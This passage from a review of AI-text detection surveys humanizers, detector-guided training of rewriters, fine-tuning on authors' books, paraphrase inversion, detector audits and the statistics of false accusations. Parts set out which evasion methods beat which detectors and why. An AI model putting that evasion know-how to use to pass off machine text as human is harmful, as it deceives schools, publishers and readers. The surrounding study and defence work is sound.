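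| Version | Passed the stand-in detector | Average words | Distinct words as a share of all words | Repetition of three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 551 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Full training, light penalty | 98.5% | 374 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Full training, stronger penalty | 80.3% | 434 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Add-on, no penalty | 80.3% | 559 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Add-on, light penalty | 9.1% | 554 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
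| Add-on, stronger penalty | 0% | 557 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The headline figure of 98.5% depends on retrying. With one attempt per request, the best version passed 59.1% of the time, and the add-on without a penalty passed 30.3% of the time. Retrying helps only someone who can check each draft against a detector similar to the one they have to pass.

The successful models got past the detector by writing more simply. The best version's texts were about a third shorter than the original model's, used a smaller vocabulary and repeated short phrases more than twice as often. They also scored as easier to read on a standard readability formula. Full training without a penalty made the model repeat the same tokens over and over. No human readers evaluated the results, and a reward that measures only evasion doesn't encourage good writing. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that a high pass rate isn't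 evidence of human-like writing.

In the competition, the fully trained model came sixth and the add-on without a penalty came seventh. Their advantage over the stand-in carried over only partly to detectors they hadn't trained against. StealthRL showed the same weakness when GPTZero and Pangram recognised its paraphrases. A model trained against one detector learns what that detector misses. The fine-tuned GPT-4o models instead learned how a novelist writes from the novelist's books, with no detector involved, which probably explains why they got past two commercial detectors.

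### Why training reaches habits that a prompt doesn't

The mathematics of preference optimization suggests one reason. At the optimum given earlier, the model's odds between two wordings are its starting odds times a multiplier that depends on how the reward model scores them. Samples of an author's prose in the prompt change the starting odds, because a language model gives higher probability to text that resembles what is already in the prompt. The samples don't change the multiplier unless the reward model learned to favour faithful imitation when the prompt asks for it.

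Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's starting odds of choosing a stock phrase over a plainer wording are 1 to 50, and that the reward multiplies those odds by 20. The assistant's odds are then 2 to 5. Samples from an author who avoids the phrase might lower the starting odds to 1 to 200, which the reward raises to 1 to 10. The assistant now imitates the author better, but its odds of using the phrase are still 20 times what they would be without the reward.

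Fine-tuning on the author's books adjusts the weights that produce both the starting odds and the multiplier, so that the log-perplexity of the author's passages falls. Whenever the model gives "palpable" a high probability where the author wrote something else, the adjustment lowers that probability. A single book provides tens of thousands of such corrections, and they affect everything the model writes afterwards.

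Some of the evidence fits this account. Adding samples to the prompt hardly helped in Wang and colleagues' tests, and training on more books hardly affected readers' preferences in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, so the amount of an author's writing seems to matter less than whether the weights change. But the comparison doesn't fully separate these two factors, because even the smallest training set was dozens of times larger than the 20 samples in the prompt.

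How far training moves the model may matter more than how many weights it can change. Xu and colleagues' method largely failed when they retrained only the output layer, but it worked when they lightly trained the whole model. In Tommasel and Rodriguez's experiment, an add-on could shift the model far enough, but not when a penalty held it back.

### How far the result on novelists extends

The result for the fine-tuned GPT-4o models is based on 30 short excerpts. Pangram flagged one, so its true detection rate could be as high as about 17%, and GPTZero flagged none, so its rate could be as high as about 12%. Even these rates would be far below those for prompted models.

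All of the excerpts were literary, and Milička and colleagues found that post-trained models shifted furthest from human style in fiction. Fine-tuning therefore removed a strong fingerprint in this case, but the models wrote in the same genre they had just trained on. A student or a company usually wants something else, such as an essay on a set question. Dhingra and Pruthi found that Pangram gave high machine scores to a base model's answers to health questions, although that model had no assistant post-training. A model fine-tuned on a novelist's prose might also get high machine scores on that kind of task.

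The detectors also date from 2025, and Pangram's developers have since improved its detection of humanized text. Both detectors learn from the output of widely available models, so their training data presumably included no text from a private copy trained on one novelist. This makes the test realistic, because an evader wouldn't publish the model, but the test doesn't show that the copies have no fingerprint of their own.

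Other experiments suggest that they do. Modarres and colleagues could tell lightly adapted copies of a model from the original somewhat better than chance. Rivera Soto and colleagues built a rewriter that also learned to imitate particular people. Single texts from it got past every detector they tried, but large enough pools of texts did not. Both results come from smaller models, and the classifier in the first had samples from the adapted copies. A publisher who suspects that a manuscript comes from a private model has no such samples, but can compare it with the author's published books. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test a style-embedding detector in either role.

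They also did not pool texts, since each fine-tuned model wrote one excerpt. Pooling would be easy in the case that worries them most, because a 100,000-word novel contains about 220 excerpts of the length they tested. If Pangram flagged 3% of them, the book would have about seven flagged excerpts. If it wrongly flags one human text in 10,000, a human novel would usually have none. Checking the whole book would therefore make the difference clear, even though 97% of the excerpts passed. But the 3% comes from a single excerpt by one of 30 models. Pangram might flag that model often and the other 29 never, in which case pooling would not help detect a novel by one of those 29.

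## What evasion costs and whether detectors can catch up

Most people who want to evade a detector will paste their text into a commercial humanizer rather than train a private model on a novelist's books. The main drawback is damage to the text. Detector companies can subscribe to the same humanizers and train on the output, but this tends to cause more false alarms. In studies, which side seems to be winning depends a good deal on which one the researchers let adapt last.

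### What humanizers do to the facts

In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang and colleagues checked whether specific details survive a humanizer. They used the October 2026 round of a public leaderboard, in which 11 commercial humanizers rewrote the same 33 machine-written essays, blog posts, emails and news articles, and seven commercial detectors scored the results. A program listed the numbers, dates, names and quoted passages in each source text, then looked for each one in the rewrite. Numbers had to match in value, and quotations word for word.

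Twenty of the 33 texts contained details such as numbers, names or quotations. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one detail in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts. Quotations fared worst, with no tool keeping more than 4 of the 15 intact. But only six of the 15 were statements by named people. Most of the others were text like sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which a tool can reword without making anything false, so counting quotations inflates the overall rates. Without quotations, the rates ranged from 11% to 58%, and ten of the 11 tools still altered a number or a name in at least a fifth of the documents.

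The two tools that evaded detection least, with average human scores below 20%, still altered details in 55% and 45% of the documents (32% and 21% without quotations). The tool that evaded best, which scored 96%, altered details in 65%, while another that scored 87% did so in only 35%. Across all the tools, the rank correlation between keeping details and evading detection was −0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable trade-off. But the estimate leans towards one, and with 20 documents per tool each rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so a moderate trade-off could easily exist.

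An open humanizer with 12 billion parameters kept at least 97% of the numbers and almost 99% of the names in passages from US federal agencies. But it reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quotations, mostly statements by named people, despite instructions to leave quotations unchanged.

### What each measure of meaning misses

Most evasion studies measure preserved meaning in other ways. The public leaderboards use embedding similarity, which measures how close the vectors of the original and the rewrite are. Each vector summarises a whole passage, so one wrong date or missing name barely changes it. DEPO instead compares the texts token by token, which penalises a faithful rewrite for using new words.

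Xu and colleagues had a language model grade their rewrites, and the model largely overlooked the details invented in the sandcastle story. A grader that checks for overall meaning misses this kind of error.

In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers by hand and sorted them into three tiers of quality. The worst inserted made-up citations, rows of question marks or stray fragments of code. When asked to choose the more fluent of each original and its rewrite, GPT-4o preferred the rewrite 26% of the time for the best tier, 15% for the middle one and 3% for the worst, so even good humanizers usually make prose less fluent. The test didn't measure accuracy, however, so a smoothly written falsehood would count in a tool's favour.

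The fact-checking program also misses some errors. One rewrite changed advice to rest two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before. The program counted the 2 as preserved because "a second ride" appeared elsewhere in the text. It also checks only for missing details, so it can't detect invented ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) includes a machine-written news story about a bill that failed in a vote of the North Dakota Senate. The humanized version adds a state employee who testifies against the bill, and it ends by blaming "a recent court loss". The program would have caught a reworded quotation in that story but neither of these additions.

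Wang and colleagues validated the program only against AI annotators. One annotator disputed 5 of the 31 changes the program had flagged, so some of the reported damage is probably not real.

How much this matters depends on who is evading detection. Someone filling websites with advertising copy may not care about a wrong date, but a student answering a question about a set document would lose marks for it.

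### Retraining on humanized text

Masrour and colleagues at Pangram conducted their survey to build a detector that humanizers couldn't fool. They trained two versions of a classifier based on a 12-billion-parameter language model. One learned from human texts and their machine-written mirrors. The other, DAMAGE, also learned from humanized text, which made up under 1% of its training data.

They ran both human and machine essays through the humanizers and kept the original labels, so the classifier had to detect what remained of the source and couldn't simply treat signs of a humanizer as evidence of machine writing. They used only the best tier of humanizers. When they included all of them, the share of human essays wrongly flagged rose from about 3.5% to 6%, perhaps because the worst tools' errors look like those of weak human writers.

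The test set consisted of school and university essays, many by people learning English, and machine-written essays on the same subjects. The table gives results at a false-positive rate of 5% and at each detector's default threshold.

| Detector | Machine text caught at 5% | Humanized text caught at 5% | Humanized text caught by default | Human text flagged by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
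| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Pangram classifier without humanized text | 100% | 95.7% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| DAMAGE | 100% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

At the same false-positive rate, DAMAGE, the retrained classifier, caught only 2.6 percentage points more humanized text than the ordinary Pangram classifier, because the ordinary one could already recognise most of it. At the default threshold the gain was 24 points, but the false-positive rate rose more than tenfold. In a batch of 1,000 essays, 50 of them humanized, DAMAGE would then catch about 12 more humanized essays and wrongly flag about 30 more human ones. Pangram says it has several internal models that catch humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they flag too many human writers.

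Masrour and colleagues then tried to evade DAMAGE by fine-tuning GPT-4o to rewrite text like the humanized essays that had got past it. DAMAGE, with no further training, still caught 93.2% of the rewritten essays at its default threshold and all of them at a 5% false-positive rate. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning couldn't erase GPT-4o's own patterns. But this was a mild attack, since the rewriter learned from finished examples and not from the detector's scores. DEPO, which did learn from a detector's scores, got nearly all its rewrites past that detector.

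Adam and colleagues describe how GPTZero's developers similarly attack their own detector, in several levels of "red teaming", and train it on the results. In *Detecting AI-Humanized Text*, Thomas reports that GPTZero caught 93.5% of 1,000 texts from more than 12 paraphrasing tools, while Originality.ai caught 57.3% and version 3 of Pangram 50.2%. These are GPTZero's own figures, on texts it collected, and they come with no false-positive rate. Pangram's figures favour its own detector, with a reported fourfold rise in version 3.2's detection rate on an internal set of humanized text. Taken literally, this means that version 3 caught no more than a quarter of that set.

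### Undoing the paraphrase

A defender can also repair the text instead of changing the detector. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, trained Mistral 7B to turn paraphrases back into the original texts. Training data is easy to make, because anyone can run known texts through a paraphraser. The method relies on paraphrasers changing text in consistent ways, which a second model can learn to reverse. In one of their examples, the paraphraser changed "segmenting brain tumors" in a machine-written sentence to "separating brain tumours", and the inversion model restored the original verb.

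Inverting text that was never paraphrased can do harm, so the method first checks whether the text was paraphrased. One version uses a trained classifier. The other runs the inversion model on every text and counts the edits, since the model changes ordinary human text much less than it changes a paraphrase. An ordinary detector then scores the recovered text.

The test mixed human texts, paraphrases of human texts and paraphrases of machine texts, and only the last group counted as machine-written. A detector that reacted to the paraphraser's style would wrongly flag the paraphrased human texts. With the trained classifier, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.89 on Reddit comments, from 0.92 to 0.98 on research abstracts and from 0.91 to 0.96 on film reviews. Across seven detectors and the three kinds of text, Rivera Soto and colleagues report an average improvement of 22% relative to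 each detector's starting value. The average rise in AUROC is about 0.12, and some of the detectors that gained most still performed poorly.

The version that counts edits was less dependable. On research abstracts it often failed to recognise paraphrases, and six of the seven detectors did worse with it than with no repair. Rivera Soto and colleagues also report that inversion works on paraphrasers that weren't used in training, which matters because a defender seldom knows which paraphraser the evader used. They give AUROC but not the catch rate at a low false-positive rate, so it is hard to say how much the method would help someone judging a single essay.

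Evaders can use the same training task. Xu and colleagues trained their base-model rewriter on it with only human originals, so it learned to produce human wording. An inversion model trained on ordinary paraphrases has no obvious way to undo the rewriter's changes, because the rewriter doesn't have an assistant's paraphrasing habits.

Defenders next used inversion to learn how to represent style. *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* trains a small language model to rebuild a Reddit comment from a machine paraphrase and two vectors computed from the original, one for its meaning and one for its style. The researchers froze the network that produces the meaning vector, so the style network could improve only by recording what the paraphrase had changed and the meaning vector had left out. The training needs no information about who wrote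 the comments.

The researchers tested the style network on models and kinds of writing it had not been trained on. With five samples from the model being detected, it scored 0.96 averaged over false-positive rates up to 1%, which corresponds to catching about 92% of the machine texts. The best earlier style network scored 0.89, or about 78%. With only one sample, the new network scored 0.69, or about 38%, the same as Binoculars. On the sentence-matching test where LUAR scored 5 out of 100, the new network scored 25. Its vectors therefore reflect content less than LUAR's do, but they still mostly reflect content.

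The detector's scores fell as the researchers used DIPPER to paraphrase more of the test texts. They stayed above 0.90 even with most of the texts paraphrased, but only when the reference samples included some of DIPPER's output. The network had trained only on paraphrases by Mistral 7B, so it could handle a new paraphraser, but the defender still needed to know which paraphraser to collect samples from.

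### Independent tests of commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, ran the most complete independent test of AI-text detectors in 2025. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, covering news, blogs, Amazon reviews, restaurant reviews, résumés and novels. For each one, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a passage on the same topic and of the same length. The economists scored all the passages with Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open classifier that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 output.

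On undisguised text of medium or greater length, the three commercial detectors made few errors when Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold to suit the data. They picked the threshold that maximises

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate,

which treats a missed machine text and a false accusation as equally bad. Because they set the thresholds on the same passages they used for testing, the results are somewhat flattering. Pangram also did well on passages under 50 words, where GPTZero missed up to 44% of the machine text in some categories.

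They then ran every machine passage through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer, at its default settings. Across the four models and six kinds of writing, the share that each detector missed was:

- Pangram, 0% to 5%
- Originality.ai, 2% to 21%
- GPTZero, 26% to 77%
- the open classifier, 15% to 95%

Jabarian and Imas argue that an institution should set a limit on false accusations, which they call a policy cap, and then compare detectors under it. For each cap, they set each detector's threshold to keep false positives at or near that rate and recorded how much machine text it missed. The table gives the results for undisguised text by Claude Opus 4, the hardest of the four models for most detectors to catch.

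| Detector | Missed with a cap of 0.01% | Missed with a cap of 0.5% | Missed with a cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.8% | 0.35% | 0.15% |
| Originality.ai | 51% | 23% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Open classifier | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

GPTZero's jump from 100% to 2.9% mostly reflects how it reports scores. It wrongly flagged 0.71% of the human passages, about 14 of them, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so those passages must have had scores close to the maximum. The only way to get its false positive rate below 0.5% was to flag nothing. The sample is also too small to measure rates as low as the strictest cap, because one error among 1,992 human passages, which is what Pangram recorded, gives a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap.

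The human passages may also have been easy to classify. Half were excerpts from pre-2000 novels on Project Gutenberg, and Masrour and colleagues list old novels from that site among Pangram's training data. Most importantly, Jabarian and Imas applied the caps only to undisguised text, so their study doesn't show how much humanized text Pangram would catch under a strict limit on false accusations.

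They expected their results to become outdated quickly and recommended regular public audits, like stress tests for banks. GPTZero, again a vendor testing its own product, later reran the undisguised part of their corpus with a December 2025 version of its detector. It reported catching 99.3% of the machine text, against 98.9% for Pangram, with one false positive each. GPTZero also complains, reasonably, that researchers often treat detectors as if they never changed and don't name the version they used.

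The research group Epoch AI did name its versions when it tested the same three detectors as they stood in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote passages of about 500 words, either from a plain request or imitating an author whose work they had seen. The detectors missed almost none of the passages written from plain requests. Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, and the miss rates rose to between 24% and 29% for scientific writing. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages. Epoch AI didn't test humanizers.

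Detectors did much worse in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). After a commercial humanizer rewrote machine-written research abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero each caught fewer than 4% of them. The table lists this result with the others on humanized text.

| Test | Who produced the figures | Humanized text | Caught by GPTZero | Caught by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues | Pangram staff | Essays | 60% | 98% (DAMAGE) |
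| Jabarian and Imas | Independent | One tool, six kinds of writing | 23–74% | 95–100% |
| Thomas | GPTZero staff | More than 12 tools | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | Independent | One tool, research abstracts | under 4% | under 4% |

Each company's detector did best in the company's own test, and Pangram's scores in the two independent tests differ by more than 90 points. Those two tests used different humanizers, different kinds of text and detector versions about a year apart, any of which could account for much of the gap. A good result against one humanizer is evidently weak evidence of how a detector will do against another.

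Pangram reports that its newest version has a catch rate of 98.83% across 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder (2026). *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) puts the false-positive rate at 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000. These are also the company's own figures. An independent study, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), found very low false-positive rates for both Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT, although the rates rose sharply when "mixed" verdicts counted as flags.

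On adversarial text, a journalist at Indicator tested Pangram with 2,154 samples and was "relatively impressed", but warned against treating any detector as infallible. The October leaderboard that Wang and colleagues used is less encouraging, with nine of the 11 humanizers getting an average human score of at least 60% across the seven commercial detectors.

### Who adapts last

Most studies of evasion let only one side adapt. Guided paraphrasing, DEPO and StealthRL worked against fixed detectors, which is the best case for the evader, while paraphrase inversion dealt with fixed paraphrasers, which is the best case for the defender. Jabarian and Imas, like Epoch AI, tested existing detectors and evasion methods without adapting either.

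Three studies come closer to a real contest between evaders and detectors. RADAR trained a detector and a paraphraser against each other in 2023, so both kept adapting. But on Masrour and colleagues' essays, RADAR wrongly flagged 52% of the human texts at its default threshold, and DEPO later evaded it easily. Training a detector against its own paraphraser doesn't seem to prepare it for other people's. Masrour and colleagues gave each side one turn, and the evader went last but used a mild attack. The evader also went last in Rivera Soto and colleagues' 2026 study of imitating Reddit users, which trained the rewriter against a detector built to catch it. None of the three let a determined evader and a commercial detector respond to each other over several rounds.

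Detector companies can buy a commercial humanizer and train on its output, so its advantage should last only until they do. This may have happened to the humanizer that defeated Pangram and GPTZero in the study of research abstracts published in August 2026. On the October leaderboard it evaded detection least of the humanizers tested, and its rewrites had an average human score of 13%. The leaderboard used different texts and a different set of detectors, though, so the result may reflect an easier test rather than improved detectors.

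Defenders have no output from a private rewriter to train on. The clearest example is the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o that imitated novelists. A detector trained on known methods may still work, as Armstrong's attribution classifier largely did, even on kinds of rewriting left out of its training. How well it works probably depends on how the private rewriter was made. A rewriter built from a familiar assistant, like Masrour and colleagues' copy of GPT-4o, may keep some of that assistant's habits, while a base model trained on human prose has fewer of them to keep.

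A general-purpose model may also catch text that trained detectors miss. Wang and colleagues scored the leaderboard's rewrites with the same model they had tried on humanized federal texts. It gave the best evader's output an average AI probability of 86%, while the seven commercial detectors had rated that output 96% human. Wang and colleagues had no human texts of the same kinds for comparison, so part of that score could reflect a general tendency to answer "AI". They did have human originals for the federal agency passages, where the model caught 57% of humanized rewrites at a 5% false-positive rate, while Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT, RADAR and an older classifier caught between 5% and 20%.

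The evader has the advantage at first, because anyone can run a draft through a public detector and revise it until it passes. But the evader can't change the text after submitting it, and a school or journal that keeps its files can check them again with a later detector. Price limits how often anyone will do this. Pangram 4 costs $0.05 per 100 words, a two- to tenfold increase according to The Decoder. Desai and colleagues calculate that checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words costs $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model that did about as well on their benchmark.

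## Is a surviving fingerprint enough to show where a text came from?

If a school rechecks an old essay with a newer detector and the essay is flagged, the school still has to judge how likely the flag is to be right. Evasion makes flags less reliable even when it only weakens the fingerprint, because the detector catches fewer machine-written texts but wrongly flags just as many human-written ones.

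### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are machine-written. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the machine texts and 9 of the 900 human ones, so 91% of its flags are right. If π is the share of machine texts, Bayes' theorem gives the general formula

P(machine | flag) = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are right |
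|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| 20% | 5% | 20 | 45 | 31% |

The fingerprint survives in all three rows, because the detector flags machine texts at a higher rate than human ones. But in the last row, most flagged texts would be human-written. After evasion, the lack of a flag is also weak evidence that a person wrote the text. In the second row, 80 of the 971 unflagged texts (8%) are machine-written, only slightly below the 10% expected before running the detector.

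A weak fingerprint can still be convincing if the detector almost never flags human text. If a detector catches only 20% of machine texts, its false-positive rate has to be below about 0.12% for 95% of its flags to be right. Pangram reports that its newest version flags one human text in 24,000, or about 0.004%, which is far below that threshold.

The false positive rate also has to hold for the writer in question. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) reports that a threshold set to flag 5% of human texts in English flagged 11.82% of human texts in Spanish. If the last row of the table used that rate, only 16% of flags would be correct.

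In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 open detectors at their default settings on academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, comparing each original with a version corrected by a human editor. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, when machine writing was rare, false-positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple detector based on word ranks. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered the MAGE detector's from 17% to 8%. The author and the content stayed the same, so editing alone can raise or lower a writer's risk of being accused, depending on the detector. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

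### How common machine text is

The chance that a flagged text is machine-written depends as much on the share of machine texts as on the detector's error rates. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector that correctly classifies 95% of machine texts and 95% of human ones. Its flags are right 95% of the time if half of all essays are machine-written, but only 16% of the time if one in a hundred is.

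The actual share of AI-written text varies about as widely. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an open version of Pangram on English web pages for the Pew Research Center. It flagged 10% of the pages collected in July 2026, and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. On .edu sites it flagged about 1%. It also flagged about 0.5% of .edu pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have written them, so perhaps half of the recent .edu flags are false. On .com sites it flagged about 9% in early 2026, and by the same reasoning only about a tenth of those flags would be false.

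At the other extreme, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that 56% of applicants to an American master's programme in 2025 sent at least one essay that GPTZero classed as AI-written, although all had signed a statement that they hadn't used AI. A flag is much more likely to be correct in such a group. The rate was 69% for international applicants and 39% for domestic ones, so strictly applying Bayes' theorem would count the same flag more heavily against an international applicant, which few schools would want to defend.

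Teachers don't usually see any of these rates. They see a number such as "98% AI-generated", which, as Schnell points out, may be a rescaled score or the share of sentences that look machine-written. Even a true probability depends on an assumed share of machine-written texts. If a detector's makers calibrated it on equal numbers of human and machine texts, 98% means that the evidence favours a machine by 49 to 1. The probability that a machine wrote the text is then 84% if 10% of texts are machine-written, and 33% if 1% are.

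### When the flagged text is only partly machine-written

This arithmetic assumes that every text is either human or machine-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, the August 2026 study in which a humanizer got almost everything past Pangram and GPTZero, also tested text that mixes the two. It used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, from 2013–2015 and 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three versions of each. It refined the abstract given only the abstract, refined it with the whole article for context, and wrote a new abstract from the article. The table shows the share of each kind of text that the detectors flagged, at a score of 0.5 or more, before any humanizing.

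| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Refined on its own | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Refined with the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Newly written | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

The researchers separately count the abstracts that Gemini refined, and they do so in two ways. Pangram's scores are the same in both, but if these abstracts are machine texts, it missed 36% of the older ones, and if they are human texts with some help, it wrongly flagged the other 64%.

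The researchers' conclusion from the second reading, that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than cheating with a humanizer, goes further than the experiment supports. Their prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, with at least some changes, which is much more than correcting grammar. They acknowledge this and didn't test grammar correction alone. GPTZero's "AI written" category also includes human text that a model has rewritten, so many of these flags are correct by GPTZero's own definition.

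The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The detectors flagged none of the 306 old abstracts, but the true rate could still be about 1%. They caught fewer than 4% of humanized texts, so if a tenth of submissions were humanized, the share of flags that are correct could be anything from about a third to all.

Schnell describes how many kinds of writing fall between the two labels. One writer asks a model only to correct grammar, another writes every sentence from a machine's outline, and a third supplies the argument and then rebuilds a machine's draft paragraph by paragraph. The ideas, the structure and the words can each come from a different source. In Schnell's notation, Z is the full history of a document and X is the finished text. Whoever labels a detector's training data applies some rule g that reduces each history to a label,

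Y = g(Z),

and the detector learns to guess Y from X. A school that has a different rule in mind can get an accurate answer to the wrong question.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct can depend heavily on whether human essays refined by a model count as machine-written. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, 100 are wholly machine-written, 200 are human essays that a model has refined, and 700 are untouched human essays. A detector that flags 90% of the machine-written essays, 64% of the refined ones and 1% of the rest would flag 225 essays. Of those flags, 97% are correct if refined essays count as machine-written, and 40% if they count as human.

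Detectors could give more detailed answers. GPTZero already has a "mixed" category, and the best model that Desai and colleagues tested could usually tell both who wrote a text and who had its ideas. But correctly identifying who wrote the words doesn't prove misconduct. Schnell distinguishes four claims: that a text resembles machine writing, that a machine produced it, that a particular student used the machine, and that doing so broke a rule. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, and style is mainly evidence for the first two.

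The extra evidence has to be independent of the detector, such as drafts, a version history or the student's own explanation of the argument. If a flag is right 31% of the time, the odds that a machine wrote the essay are 20 to 45. An independent finding that is ten times as likely with a machine-written essay as with a human-written one raises those odds to 200 to 45, or 82%. A second detector adds much less, because it reacts to many of the same habits. Before humanizing, Pangram's and GPTZero's scores on the abstracts had a rank correlation of over 0.7.

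### Does human writing stay still?

A false-positive rate describes the human texts it was measured on, and people may write differently later. In September 2026, TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reported an analysis by Fırat Mıhcı, a computational linguist who founded a humanizer company. Mıhcı argues that a model can rewrite another model's draft until the usual signs of AI writing disappear, and a journal editor then accepts it for publication under a person's name. Anyone who later collects that journal's articles as examples of human writing will include it.

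The evidence is a count of AI-associated words in 18,989 research abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022 the rate rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. In mathematics it rose from 0.9 to 1.3, which could be chance. These figures show that models have influenced published writing, but not how much rewritten text has been published, because a successful rewrite removes the words the analysis counts. Mıhcı also has a commercial interest in the idea that humanized text passes unnoticed.

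There is better evidence that recent collections are contaminated with machine text in general. According to Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts*, a study in *Science Advances* estimated that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. Detector developers can avoid the problem by using only human text from before ChatGPT, but that text will become a poorer guide to how people write as it ages.

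People pick up words from chatbots. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts screened for unscripted speech. The use of words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release, compared with an estimate of their use without it. In an experiment with 496 people, a short conversation with a chatbot led participants to use its words, even after a distracting task.

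People may also avoid such words. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" and similar words began to fall in research abstracts in April 2024, soon after researchers had pointed them out, while "significant", which had drawn less attention, kept rising. GPT-4o, which another group had given as the cause of the fall, was not released until May. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall in the full text of papers from a large conference on human–computer interaction, but gives more weight to newer models than to authors' caution in explaining the fall.

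In an experiment on opinion pieces, *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found that writers who had been told an AI detector would check their work didn't measurably change their style. However, judges picked the warned writers' pieces as the human ones slightly more often than those of unwarned writers, 54% of the time.

A list of telltale words goes out of date within a year or two. A broader fingerprint should last longer, because human style as a whole seems to change slowly. Kosch and colleagues compared 14,262 papers from 1982 to 2026 and found that prose had become denser, a trend that began before ChatGPT, and vocabulary more varied, but that the overall pattern of function words had barely changed.

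Most of the flags on recent abstracts in the August study therefore probably reflect real use of models, since Pangram flagged 15% of the recent abstracts and none of the older ones. The differences between subjects are puzzling, though. Pangram flagged 27% of recent abstracts in theology, 10% in computer science and 2% in chemistry, whereas an earlier study of more than a million papers, cited by Kosch and colleagues, found that machine editing grew fastest in computer science. The detectors are somewhat more sensitive to theology than to chemistry, but not enough to explain such a large gap.

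### A match may show ancestry

Attribution has a further weakness, which is that a classifier can only name models it knows. Modarres and colleagues, who could often identify a model after a paraphrase, say that their tests assume a fixed list of candidates. A classifier of this kind typically divides its confidence among the listed models. If pᵢ(x) is the probability that model i would write text x, and every model is equally likely beforehand, then

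P(model i | x) = pᵢ(x) / Σⱼ pⱼ(x).

Suppose a text has a log-probability of −210 under one listed model and −220 under another. The formula assigns it to the first with over 99.99% confidence. If its log-probability is −150 under an unlisted model, that model is a far better candidate, but the calculation doesn't include it.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares probabilities in this way. It learns how each *family* of models writes, so it can recognise later versions of a family it has already seen. It could still misattribute text from a family it has not seen, unless it also rejected texts that fit every family badly.

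*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) tested this kind of rejection on image generators. A classifier was trained to recognise 17 generators and then tested on images from ten others. Its low confidence usually identified images from the unfamiliar generators. It did worst on fine-tuned variants of the generators in its training set, confidently attributing their images to a related generator from that set. A private copy of a language model might lead to the same mistake, so text from the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o that imitated novelists could be attributed to ordinary GPT-4o or to another model entirely.

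Distillation causes a similar confusion between companies. A student model trained on a teacher's answers learns to give high probability to the teacher's wording, and so picks up some of its habits. Modarres and colleagues found that students remain distinguishable from their teachers, but their classifier had samples from both. If a classifier's candidates include the teacher but not the student, it may well attribute the student's text to the teacher.

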